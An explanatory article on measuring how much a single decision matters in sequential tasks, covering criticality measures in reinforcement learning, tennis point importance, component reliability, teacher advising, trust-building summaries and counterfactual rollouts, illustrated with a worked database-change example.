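# Measuring how much a single decision matters within a sequential task

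## What it means for a decision to matter

Decision importance, or criticality, is how much the outcome of a task depends on the choice made at one step. It applies to any agent, human or artificial, that completes a task through a sequence of choices. Most of the formal work on it comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards.

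A common example is the video game Pong, in which a player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) point out in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away, because the player has plenty of time to correct it. When the ball is close to the paddle, the same wrong move can lose the point.

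Measuring this difference is useful both after a run and during one. A failed run can contain thousands or even millions of steps, and an analyst who wants to know why a shipment arrived 20 hours late could use the measurements to find and read only the few that affected the delay. An operator who supervises several drones or trucks could use them to watch whichever one is about to take an action with serious consequences, but would need them quickly and before the outcome is known.

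Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, focus instead on training. A driving teacher who tells a student to watch out, without saying what to do, conveys only that the next choice matters. A learning program can use the same kind of hint. In a toy network of branching roads, their program used such hints to settle on the best route after about 1,000 attempts, compared with about 6,000 for a standard method.

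### Tennis points and machine parts

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Carl Morris (1977) defined the importance of a tennis point as a difference between two probabilities: the server's chance of winning the game after winning the point, minus the chance after losing it. Newton and Aslam (2006), in *Monte Carlo Tennis*, write this as

I(i, j) = P(i+1, j) − P(i, j+1),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the server wins the game from a score of i points to j. They use the same difference for a game within a set and for a set within a match. If points are independent of each other, a point can affect the match only through its game, and the game only through its set. The importance of the point for the whole match is then the product of the three differences.

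A tennis server who wins 60% of points and trails 30-40 loses the game by losing the next point. Winning it brings the score to deuce, from which this server wins the game 69% of the time. The point's importance is the difference between those chances of winning the game, 0.69. At 40-0, winning the point wins the game, but a server who loses the point still wins the game 95% of the time, so the importance is only 0.05. Newton and Aslam found that 30-40 is the most important point and 40-0 the least important for every server who wins more than half of the points, as professionals typically do. Players disagree about which point matters most. The most common answers are 15-30 and 30-15, and some name the first point of a game.

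Newton and Aslam also simulated a player whose chance of winning the point rises by 20% at the most important score and falls by 20% at the least important one. That player won slightly more matches. They attributed the gain to frequency, since 40-0 can occur only once in a game, while the equivalent of 30-40 can recur any number of times after deuce. How much a step matters when it arises is therefore separate from how often it arises.

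Engineers measure the importance of machine parts in the same way. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* credits Birnbaum (1969) with a measure of how fast a system's reliability changes with the reliability of one part while the other parts stay the same, which is a partial derivative. Huseby and Dahl's *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo, defines it as the probability that the part is critical, meaning that the other parts are in a state where the system works if this part works and fails if it fails. In a system that needs two of its three parts, a part is critical when exactly one of the other two works. That holds in two of the four possible combinations of the other two parts' states, so if all four are equally likely, each part has an importance of 1/2.

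The derivative and the probability are equal when parts fail independently. If a part works with probability p, the system's reliability is p times its reliability with the part working, plus (1 − p) times its reliability with the part broken. The derivative of that sum with respect to p is the difference between the two reliabilities, which is Morris's formula with a working part in place of a won point.

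A point is won or lost and a part works or fails, so there is only one comparison to make. An agent often has many actions to choose from, and what happens after it acts depends partly on its later choices. To measure how much a decision matters, we therefore have to specify which actions to compare and what to assume about those later choices.

### States, actions and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes. At each step, the agent observes a state and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that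 the agent takes action a in state s.

A step need not be a fixed interval of time. The chapter's examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding to go to graduate school. Anyone measuring a decision's importance must therefore first define what counts as one decision, and the result can depend on that definition. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movement in a single frame may matter little even when the player's whole response to an approaching ball, treated as one decision, determines who wins the point.

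The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the task:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.) Two averages of the return do most of the work from here on:

- The state value v(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy.
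- The action value q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that.

The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the benefit of taking action a once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start. Since v(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probability of each action, the advantages in a state average to zero under the same weighting.

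A good policy gives the right action for every state, but it doesn't show how much each action matters. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that makes several choices in a row, where the first choice alone determines whether it receives a reward of 1 or 0. Every policy that makes the right first choice is optimal, whatever it does later. The later actions in a winning run are therefore all optimal, even though they contributed nothing to the win.

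### A database change in three decisions

Consider an agent that has to change a production database. It makes three decisions on the way.

1. It opens one of two text editors, each with probability 0.5. The editor has no effect on anything that follows.
2. It makes a backup or skips it, each with probability 0.5.
3. It runs script X with probability 0.8 or script Y with probability 0.2. Script X fails 10% of the time and script Y fails 50% of the time.

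A backup rescues any failure. The return is 1 if the change succeeds and 0 if it fails, so every expected return is a probability of success.

We can calculate the values by working backwards. With a backup, success is certain whichever script the agent runs. Without one, the probability of success is 0.9 after script X and 0.5 after script Y. An agent that has skipped the backup but not yet chosen a script therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Before the backup decision, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91. It is the same at the start because the editors make no difference.

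| State | Action | Probability of the action | Probability of success | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Either editor | 0.5 each | 0.91 | 0 |
| Editor open | Make a backup | 0.5 | 1 | +0.09 |
| Editor open | Skip the backup | 0.5 | 0.82 | −0.09 |
| Backup exists | Script X | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup exists | Script Y | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| No backup | Script X | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.08 |
| No backup | Script Y | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.32 |

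The backup fits Birnbaum's scheme exactly. Making one raises the probability of success from 0.82 to 1. The difference, 0.18, is also the probability that the backup is critical, because it is critical in exactly the runs where the script fails.

How much the third decision matters depends on the state the run is in, and the step number alone does not identify that state. The choice of script changes the probability of success by 0.4 if there is no backup and has no effect if there is one. Half of all runs reach each state, so the average effect is 0.2, but the effect is not 0.2 in any actual run.

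### The importance of a state and the effect of an action

In the state without a backup, the choice matters a lot because the two scripts' expected outcomes differ by 0.4. Yet script X has an advantage of only 0.08. The agent already runs X there four times out of five, so choosing it changes the expected outcome only slightly.

If the agent instead always ran script X, the value of the state would be 0.9, the same as the action value of script X, so the advantage of running it would be zero. On any task, if an agent always takes the same action in the same state, every action it takes has an advantage of zero. For an expert Pong player with fixed habits, the advantage is zero even at the step where a slip would lose the point. Ranking steps by the advantage of the action taken therefore picks out departures from the agent's average behavior but misses dangerous moments that the agent handled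 in its usual way. Those moments may be the ones that matter to somebody deciding where to supervise.

Measuring the importance of a state means looking at actions the agent did not take, and sometimes at actions it would almost never take. Researchers therefore have to choose which ones to include.

### Four choices behind every measure

Measuring how much a decision matters requires four choices: the reference actions, the continuation policy, how to summarize outcomes, and whether to measure before or after the outcome is known. Papers often make some of these choices without stating them, and two measures both called "criticality" can disagree solely because these choices differ.

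**Reference actions** are the alternatives an analyst compares the chosen action with. Different references can give different figures that are all correct. Without a backup, script X is better than script Y by 0.4, better than a coin flip between the two by 0.2, and better than the agent's own mixture of them by 0.08.

Grushin and colleagues measure the return an agent is expected to lose if it takes uniformly random actions for n steps in a row and then goes back to its policy. With n = 1, the loss at the script decision without a backup is 0.82 − 0.7 = 0.12. The loss at the backup decision is zero because this agent already flips a coin there, even though the two options differ by 0.18. The measure suits the agents that Grushin and colleagues had in mind, which take the action they rate best, but it can be misleading for agents that choose more randomly.

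Rare but disastrous actions make the choice of reference harder. Spielberg and Azaria describe a car on a straight, empty road, where small changes in speed or steering have no meaningful effect but a sudden sharp turn puts the car into a wall. The gap between the best and worst actions is large, but the variance across all actions may be low because most of them lead to much the same result. One remedy they propose is to weight each action by the probability that the agent takes it. For a competent driver, this further lowers the importance assigned to the straight road. The lower value seems appropriate if we trust the driver, unless we are worried about a fault in the steering.

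**The continuation policy** is how the analyst assumes the agent will act after the decision. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of picking up a key, which is worth nothing if the agent never goes on to open the door. In the database task, a backup raises the probability of success by 0.18 if the agent then chooses scripts in its usual proportions. The increase is 0.1 if the agent always runs script X afterwards and 0.5 if it always runs script Y, so the backup matters most to the agent that is worst at choosing scripts. In Pong, an early paddle move is unimportant only because a capable player will correct it. If the paddle jammed one frame later, that move could decide the point.

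A decision can matter more when the player is more skilled. Spielberg and Azaria note that a chance at a three-point shot is less critical for a novice basketball player, who will probably miss anyway, than for a professional.

In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2019) treated criticality as proportional to the variance of the optimal action values, which are calculated assuming perfect play from the next step on. Their 2022 definition leaves out the optimal policy because they wanted human trainers to supply the ratings, and in many environments a human does not know what perfect play would be.

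**The summary of outcomes** turns the possible results into one number. The simplest is the difference between two expected returns, whose sign shows whether an action helped or hurt. With more than two actions, an analyst must either choose a pair to compare or measure the spread across the action values. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) defines a state's importance as the amount by which fixing the action reduces the variance of the return. The calculation assumes that all actions in the state are equally likely and that the agent follows its current policy afterwards.

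Differences between expected returns can miss effects that people care about. One way of changing the database might always cause an hour of downtime, while another causes none nine times out of ten and ten hours the tenth time. The expected downtime is one hour either way, but few administrators would be indifferent. Measuring the distance between whole distributions of returns captures this difference. Pignatelli and colleagues describe one such measure, the distributional advantage, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of returns after the action and the distribution in the state before it. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each return's probability after the action to its probability before, then averaging these logarithms using the probabilities after the action.

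In the database task the return is either 0 or 1, so the probability of success determines the whole distribution, but the choice of summary still affects the result. Making a backup lowers the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0, and skipping it raises that probability to 0.18, so the two actions have advantages of equal size, +0.09 and −0.09. Their divergences, with natural logarithms, are 0.094 for making the backup and 0.039 for skipping it. The divergence is also never negative, so it does not show whether an action helps or harms. Pignatelli and colleagues found no experiments to support this measure as a practical guide to credit.

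How much a decision matters can depend on **the time of asking**, before or after the outcome. Suppose the agent skips the backup, runs script X and succeeds. Judged before the outcome, skipping was a mistake, with an expected result 0.09 below the agent's average. Judged afterward, it did no harm, because the run would also have succeeded with a backup. If the script had failed instead, a backup would have turned the failure into a success, since a backup rescues any failure. The expected loss from skipping is the same in both runs.

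Knowing a run's outcome also changes what one should believe about the other decisions in it. The agent uses script Y in 20% of all runs, but in 0.1 / 0.18, or about 56%, of the runs that fail, all of which lack a backup. Several of the measures that Pignatelli and colleagues survey use information about what happens later in a run. One of them, the hindsight advantage, compares how often the agent takes an action in general with how often it has taken that action in runs with a given return.

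A frequency of this kind describes a group of runs, but an analyst may want to know whether script X would have succeeded in a particular run that failed with script Y and no backup. The two scripts' failure rates are not enough to answer this, because they don't show whether the fault that stopped script Y would also have stopped script X. An answer requires a further assumption about what the two scripts have in common. A structural causal model, which writes each event as a function of its causes and independent noise, makes that assumption explicit.

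## Measures based on the values of the available actions

If an analyst knows the value of every action in a state, measuring how much the choice matters there takes only arithmetic. When all the values are equal, the choice has no effect on the expected return. When they differ, researchers mostly summarize the difference in one of four ways:

- **Spread** is the best value minus the worst, max q(s, a) − min q(s, a).
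- **Best minus average** is the best value minus the plain average of all the values. It equals the expected loss from taking one uniformly random action instead of the best one.
- **The action gap** is the best value minus the second best.
- **Variance** is the average squared distance of the values from their mean.

When only two actions are available, all four measures contain the same information. In the database task, an agent that has skipped the backup chooses between scripts worth 0.9 and 0.5. The spread and the action gap are both 0.4, best minus average is 0.2, and the variance is 0.04. If the agent has made a backup, all four are zero.

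The measures can disagree once there are more actions. Here are three invented states with five actions each:

| State | Action values | Spread | Best minus average | Action gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One escape | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.16 |
| One trap | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Even steps | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The spread between the best and worst action values is the same in a state with one escape, where the agent has to find the only action that works, as in a state with one trap, where it has to avoid only a single mistake. *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) proposed variance as an alternative because the spread ignores every value between the best and the worst. But variance doesn't separate the escape from the trap either, because it treats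 distances above and below the mean alike. It does shrink when there is one bad action among very many good ones. With one trap among 200 actions, the variance is about 0.005, while the spread is still 1.

The action gap shows how accurately an agent needs to know the values. If every value estimate is off by less than half the gap, the action with the highest estimate is still the best one. A state with a gap of zero can still be dangerous, for example when two mountain paths are equally good and a third leads off a cliff.

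### Rationing a teacher's advice

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the spread to decide when one program should advise another. They credit the formula to Clouse's doctoral dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), which used it to estimate a learner's confidence. Clouse's learner asked for help when the spread in its own values was small, which indicated low confidence. Torrey and Taylor instead calculated the spread from the values of a fully trained teacher, which gave advice when the spread was large.

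Their teacher watched a student learn and could suggest an action only a fixed number of times. Under "early advising", it made all its suggestions in the first states the student met. Under "importance advising", it made suggestions only in states where the spread reached a threshold. "Mistake correcting" kept the threshold, but the student also announced each action in advance, and the teacher made a suggestion only if it would have chosen differently. Under "predictive advising", the student announced nothing, and the teacher guessed what it would do.

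In the arcade game Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The more capable students, which could reach about 3,800 points a game without help, learned no faster with early advising than with no advice. They did learn faster when the teacher gave the same number of suggestions in high-spread states (importance advising). Simpler students, which could reach about 2,600 points, benefited from early advising and slightly more from importance advising. Mistake correcting worked better than importance advising for both kinds of student.

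Torrey and Taylor also tested Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car loses a point at every step until it reaches the top, which takes a good agent about 150 steps. No single move decides the outcome, but the spread rises and falls as the car swings. With a budget of 100 suggestions, importance advising and mistake correcting tended to do slightly better than the other methods.

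Early and importance advising use the same teacher and the same number of suggestions, so comparing them tests whether the spread identifies useful moments for advice. The results varied. In Pac-Man, importance advising had no significant advantage over early advising in one of the two pairings where teacher and student used different learning algorithms, or when a simpler teacher advised a more capable student. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one, so their results show that a useful threshold often exists, but not that a teacher could pick it in advance.

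Taylor and colleagues extended the work to a duel between two units in the strategy game StarCraft, with 50 suggestions. Mistake correcting beat every other method, while neither the spread nor the variance did significantly better than early advising. In Pac-Man, they found no significant difference between the spread, the variance and the average absolute distance from the mean. Pac-Man offers at most four moves, so these measures have little room to differ. Across both papers, knowing that the student was about to make a mistake helped more reliably than knowing that the state was important.

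### Choosing moments to show people

A person deciding whether to trust an agent can't watch everything it does, so *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the spread in action values to choose which moments to show. The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps five short clips around the states with the largest spreads. Each clip shows 40 consecutive states, including 10 after the selected state, so the viewer can see what led to the decision and what followed.

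Amir and Amir tested the clips on three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty participants watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the score, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a run. The opening clips were especially misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest, probably because the strongest took more risks early in the game.

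The advantage over random clips was significant only when comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In a second experiment with 48 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high as with random clips. That experiment also tested a version that avoids showing similar scenes by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. This version raised the odds further when the two agents were close in ability. Participants' confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy, so viewers' feeling that they have seen enough is a poor test of a summary.

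Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead used the value of the best action minus the average value of the actions. They call a state critical if this difference exceeds a threshold, which fits their idea of a state where only a few actions turn out well. In their main study, 60 participants judged two policies for driving a simulated car on a highway. One had trained for longer, but they crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640. Participants saw ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute drive for each policy, then said whether they would take control of the car in various situations.

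Only the participants who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but this difference was not significant.

Huang and colleagues deliberately identified critical states from each policy's own learned values. The less trained policy's values marked some ordinary scenes as critical, which gave viewers a reason to doubt it. A policy can also make the opposite error and assign nearly equal values to stopping and driving on at a red light, which leaves the red light off its list of critical states. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of omission with 72 participants in Pong, using sets of states they had assembled by hand. Seeing a wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced trust, but the absence of a critical state did not significantly reduce it. A supervisor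 who relies on an agent's own values may therefore miss the situations where those values are least accurate.

### When there are no action values

Some agents learn a policy without estimating action values. For these agents, researchers use the policy's action probabilities as a proxy, assuming that a well-trained agent strongly favors some actions where the choice matters and spreads probability more evenly where it doesn't.

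One proxy is the policy's entropy,

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all of them equally often. Huang and colleagues count a state as critical if its entropy is below a threshold. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, likewise favor low-entropy states when they choose where an alternative run should branch off. (They describe their measure as negative entropy, but the printed formula has the sign of ordinary entropy and would favor the opposite states.)

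In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used the difference between the probabilities of an agent's most and least likely actions to identify when disturbing its view of a game would do the most damage. In Pong, this difference is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

The database task shows how much these proxies depend on the agent's training. Entropy is in bits here, so a choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1.

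| Decision | Spread | Entropy | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| Script, no backup | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Script, backup exists | 0 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

The editor choice has the highest possible entropy and no importance, as Huang and colleagues' rule predicts. Treating high entropy as a sign of importance would get this decision wrong. But the backup choice has the same entropy and does matter. The agent chooses at random whether to make a backup because it is badly trained, so Huang and colleagues' rule labels its worst habit unimportant. The two script decisions have identical probabilities, so neither proxy can show which one affects the outcome.

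Training can make entropy match importance more closely. Huang and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards an agent for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. The agent then acts less randomly only where randomness would lose it enough reward. Without that incentive, a policy may become almost deterministic everywhere, so that every state looks critical. Even with the incentive, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can exploit details of its environment to raise its entropy. For example, if a simulator cuts off steering commands at a maximum angle, a policy can vary its commands beyond that angle without changing how the car moves.

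### One absurd action

The spread depends only on the values of the best and worst actions, and the worst may be something no sensible agent would do. In Spielberg and Azaria's example of an empty road, the driver can always swerve into the wall, so the spread is large throughout an uneventful drive.

We can reproduce the problem by adding a "give up" action, which guarantees failure, to every decision in the database task. If the agent never takes this action, its behavior and the values of its other actions stay the same.

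| Decision | Original spread | Spread with "give up" | Action gap with "give up" | Standard deviation weighted by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Script, no backup | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Script, backup exists | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new option makes every decision look critical and changes their ranking. The script choice that matters most now has the smallest spread. Because the worst value is always zero, the spread now equals the value of the best action, so it is largest where the agent's prospects are best, whether or not the agent has a real choice to make.

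The action gap ignores the new option because it depends only on the top two values. Weighting by the policy's probabilities, as Spielberg and Azaria suggest, also restores the original order. *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, uses a similar measure. It defines criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when only the action at one step is random and the model continues with its most likely output afterward.

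Weighting by probability has the same drawback as the advantage, since it gives zero wherever the agent always takes the same action. A possible compromise is to calculate the spread only over actions whose probability is above a cutoff. Wehner and colleagues use a cutoff to save computing time when they search for alternative runs, discarding any action that the policy takes with a probability of 0.003 or less. The spread would then depend on the cutoff and would still leave out the effects of a fault.

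### Errors in the values

So far, the values in the database task have been exact. Real agents estimate values from experience, and a good agent has little experience of bad actions because it seldom takes them. The spread therefore depends on what may be the least accurate estimate in the state.

Torrey and Taylor's Mountain Car thresholds suggest that this happened in their experiments. For one pair of agents, the best threshold was 180, which means that, according to the teacher's values, a single wrong push added 180 steps or more. A good agent can reach the top from a standstill in about 150 steps, so one wrong push shouldn't add that many. Torrey and Taylor deliberately started all values low, and the values of rarely tried actions probably never rose far enough. The order of the states may still have been useful to the teacher, but the numbers were not believable estimates of the delay.

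Random errors in the estimates also increase the spread. Suppose all the actions in a state are equally good, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The true spread is zero, but the expected spread of the estimates is about 1.1 points with two actions, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten. A state can therefore look more important just because it has more actions.

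Amir and Amir suspect that inaccurate values made their summaries of weaker agents less useful, and propose combining the importance scores of several agents. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same difficulty with three agents that were all still learning and could advise each other. Each agent had a second neural network that learned to imitate the outputs of a fixed, random one, using only the states in the agent's training data. If the imitation error was large, the agent treated the state as unfamiliar and did not offer advice. This check does not detect actions that the agent has hardly ever tried in a familiar state.

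Accurate values can also mislead if the agent later follows a different policy from the one they were computed for. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) points out that a teacher's values are correct for a student only if the student then acts like the teacher. A beginner at Pac-Man may follow one far-sighted suggestion and then go back to playing for short-term survival, which may make the suggestion a bad one.

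In the database task, an expert teacher would calculate a spread of 0.10 for the backup choice, because its own values are based on choosing the best script next. For a student who chooses scripts at random, the spread is 0.30, so the backup choice matters three times as much.

### Thresholds and units

A spread has the same units as the return, so a threshold chosen for one task doesn't carry over to another. Taylor and colleagues used a threshold of 24 for importance advising in StarCraft and 100 in one of their Pac-Man experiments. Even within Pac-Man, the best threshold ranged from 20 to 250 depending on the teacher and student. The scale also depends on the formula, and their Pac-Man threshold for variance was 9,000. If a game's designers doubled all its scores, every spread would double and every variance would quadruple, although no decision would matter more than before.

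Lin and colleagues convert action values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of an action with value q proportional to e^(q/T), and then subtract the smallest probability from the largest. The result lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on the constant T, known as the temperature. For the script choice without a backup, the result is 0.20 with T = 1 and 0.96 with T = 0.1.

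Dividing by the largest spread in a task also gives a number between 0 and 1. This number can rank decisions within the task, but the top decision scores 1 even if no decision in the task matters much. Spreads are easier to compare across tasks when every return is a probability of success, as in the database task. Even then, a 0.4 difference in the chance of saving a company's records counts the same as a 0.4 difference in the chance of winning at Pong. Deciding which matters more requires judging how much each success is worth.

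### Ranking whole runs

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, use the spread to rank complete runs. They multiply the spread at each step by a second factor and average the products over the run. They add the second factor because they consider a state with several good actions less critical than one with a single clearly superior action, even if the spreads are equal. The trap and the escape in the table of invented states differ in this way.

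They tried several factors on runs, both good and bad, collected throughout an agent's training. The most successful was |v(s)/v(s_final)|, the value of the current state relative to that of the run's last state, which they intended as a measure of closeness to the goal. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the five runs that ranked highest by spread alone averaged a reward of 117 and lasted 1,000 steps, the time limit. With the added factor, the top five averaged 207 and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the number of steps fell only from 70.0 to 68.8.

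These results are weak evidence about the importance of decisions. The winning factor is the same for every action in a state, so it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. Runs that pass through high-value states also tend to be good runs, and Clifford and colleagues did not test whether state values alone would have ranked the runs just as well. In Acrobot, the factor may not measure closeness to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, so state values are negative and approach zero near the goal, which makes the ratio largest far from it.

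Clifford and colleagues also checked their rankings without relying on the values. They took the run that each method ranked highest, forbade the agent's original action at one step, and let the policy continue from there, repeating this for every step. With the added factor, every changed run took longer than the original in Acrobot and earned less in LunarLander. With the spread alone, some changed runs turned out better than the original.

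## Changing an action and running the task again

Action values are estimates, and they can be wrong. When the task can be repeated, an analyst can measure the effect of a decision directly by going back to it, changing the action and seeing how the task ends. Such a run is a counterfactual rollout. The procedure has five parts:

1. Save the complete state of the task at the chosen step.
2. Replace the agent's action, either with a particular alternative or with one drawn at random.
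3. Let the agent continue under the continuation policy until the task ends, and record the return.
4. Restore the saved state and repeat, several times for each action.
5. Average the returns for each action and compare the averages.

The repeats are necessary because the result of a single rollout depends partly on luck. In the database task, script Y succeeds half the time when there is no backup, so one rollout makes it look as if it always works or never works. Li (2026) points out in *The Variance of Thought* that the repeats must share the action as well as the starting state. Otherwise, the analyst can't separate the effect of the choice from the luck that followed it.

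Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) used this kind of branching to train agents in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. They picked states along ordinary runs, tried several actions from each, and followed every action with a short rollout. They called the method "vine" because the rollouts branch off the original run. It works only if the system can return to an earlier state, which they noted is usually possible only in simulation.

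### How much variance the choice removes

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, define a state's importance as the amount by which fixing the action reduces the variance of the return G:

SI(s) = Var(G | s) − E[Var(G | s, a)],

where E is an average over the actions, with equal weights. The law of total variance divides the first term into two parts:

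Var(G | s) = E[Var(G | s, a)] + Var(E[G | s, a]).

The expected return after an action, E[G | s, a], is the action value q(s, a). Substituting the second equation into the first leaves

SI(s) = Var(q(s, a)).

The variance of the action values is therefore exactly the part of the return's variance that the choice of action removes.

In the database task, an agent that has no backup and chooses between the scripts by coin flip succeeds with probability 0.7. The variance of a result that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of success times the probability of failure, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Fixing the action leaves a variance of 0.09 with script X and 0.25 with script Y, or 0.17 on average. The other 0.04 comes from the choice of script and equals the variance of the two action values, 0.9 and 0.5. About four-fifths of the variance is therefore luck, even though this is the most important decision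 in the task.

Li weights the actions by the agent's own policy instead. With these weights, the contributions of all the steps add up to the variance of the whole run, provided that the environment's randomness has its own share. The total in the database task is 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819:

| Source of variation | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of text editor | 0 |
| Choice to make or skip a backup | 0.0081 |
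| Choice of script | 0.0128 |
| Whether the chosen script works | 0.0610 |

The agent's choices account for about a quarter of the variance. They would account for all of it if the environment were deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always had the same result.

Karino and colleagues tested whether their measure could speed up learning. A learning agent usually mixes the actions it currently rates best with random ones to explore. They labeled the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical and had the agent take its best-rated action there 95% of the time. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the randomness elsewhere so that the agent explored about as much overall as a standard agent.

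One test was a maze of 121 cells, in which a column of cliffs with a single gap separated the start from the goal. Importance was highest in the gap. Over 100 runs with each method, the new method cut the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest route from 22,815 to 6,450. In the video game Breakout, where a paddle has to keep a ball in play, the new method scored higher from step 50,000 until training ended at step 2 million. With a simulated walking robot, the advantage appeared only after more than 700,000 steps.

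These experiments show that the measure can be useful, but they don't test its accuracy, because Karino and colleagues calculated it from the agents' learned values rather than from rollouts. Labeling a fixed 10% of states as critical also means that some states get the label even in a task where no decision matters. In Breakout and the walking task, raising the share from 5% to 50% made no significant difference, which suggests that the benefit did not depend on singling out a few states.

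### True criticality

True criticality is the name that Grushin and colleagues give to the expected loss from n random actions in a row. If π is the agent's policy and π′ is the same policy with those random actions inserted from step t, it equals

c(t, n; π) = E[G under π] − E[G under π′].

A random action can happen to be the one the agent would have taken anyway.

They prefer this definition to variance because it measures how much the agent loses by ignoring its policy. In one example state, the agent's action earns 100 points and each of the other 20 actions loses 100. In another, the 21 actions earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, and the agent takes the best. The variance is about 1,800 in the first state and 3,700 in the second, so by variance the second is more important. But a random action scores on average about 190 points less than the agent's action in the first state, and only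 100 less in the second.

To estimate true criticality, Grushin and colleagues run the agent to step t and save the state. They let the agent continue normally and record its discounted reward over the next h steps. They then restore the state, have the agent take n random actions before returning to its policy, and record the discounted reward over the same h steps. They run N such trials and subtract the average reward across them from the reward in the normal run.

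One normal run is enough only if everything after step t is repeatable. In a random environment, the recommended approach is to average the normal reward over N runs as well. If the simulator is deterministic but can't save a state partway through, an analyst can restart from the beginning and repeat the same actions up to step t, which takes longer. If the environment is random and its state can't be restored, the method doesn't work.

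**The horizon h** saves time by cutting rollouts short. With a discount rate γ, rewards more than h steps away carry a fraction γ^h of the total weight. If the random actions affect rewards equally, on average, at every later step, then γ^h is also the fraction of the loss that the cutoff misses. To keep this fraction below a tolerance ε, Grushin and colleagues set

h = ⌈log_γ ε⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, h is 459 steps. The assumption fails if a task gives its only reward at the end. When that reward comes after 600 steps, a 459-step rollout shows no loss, whatever the agent does. (Discounting would already have shrunk the reward to 0.2% of its size, so a longer rollout would help little unless γ were also closer to 1.)

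**The number of trials N** depends on how much the results vary. After each trial, they calculate

t_α × s / √N,

where s is the standard deviation of the losses so far and t_α is a constant from Student's t-distribution, close to 2 when there are many trials. They stop once the result is 0.2 or less, but never before the tenth trial. If the losses are normally distributed, this is meant to put the average within 0.2 of the true value with 95% confidence.

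Rare, large losses violate the assumption of normality. If one of 20 actions loses 20 points and the others lose none, the expected loss from a random action is one point, but there is a 60% chance that ten random actions all miss the harmful one. The sampled losses then have a standard deviation of zero, so the procedure stops and reports no loss.

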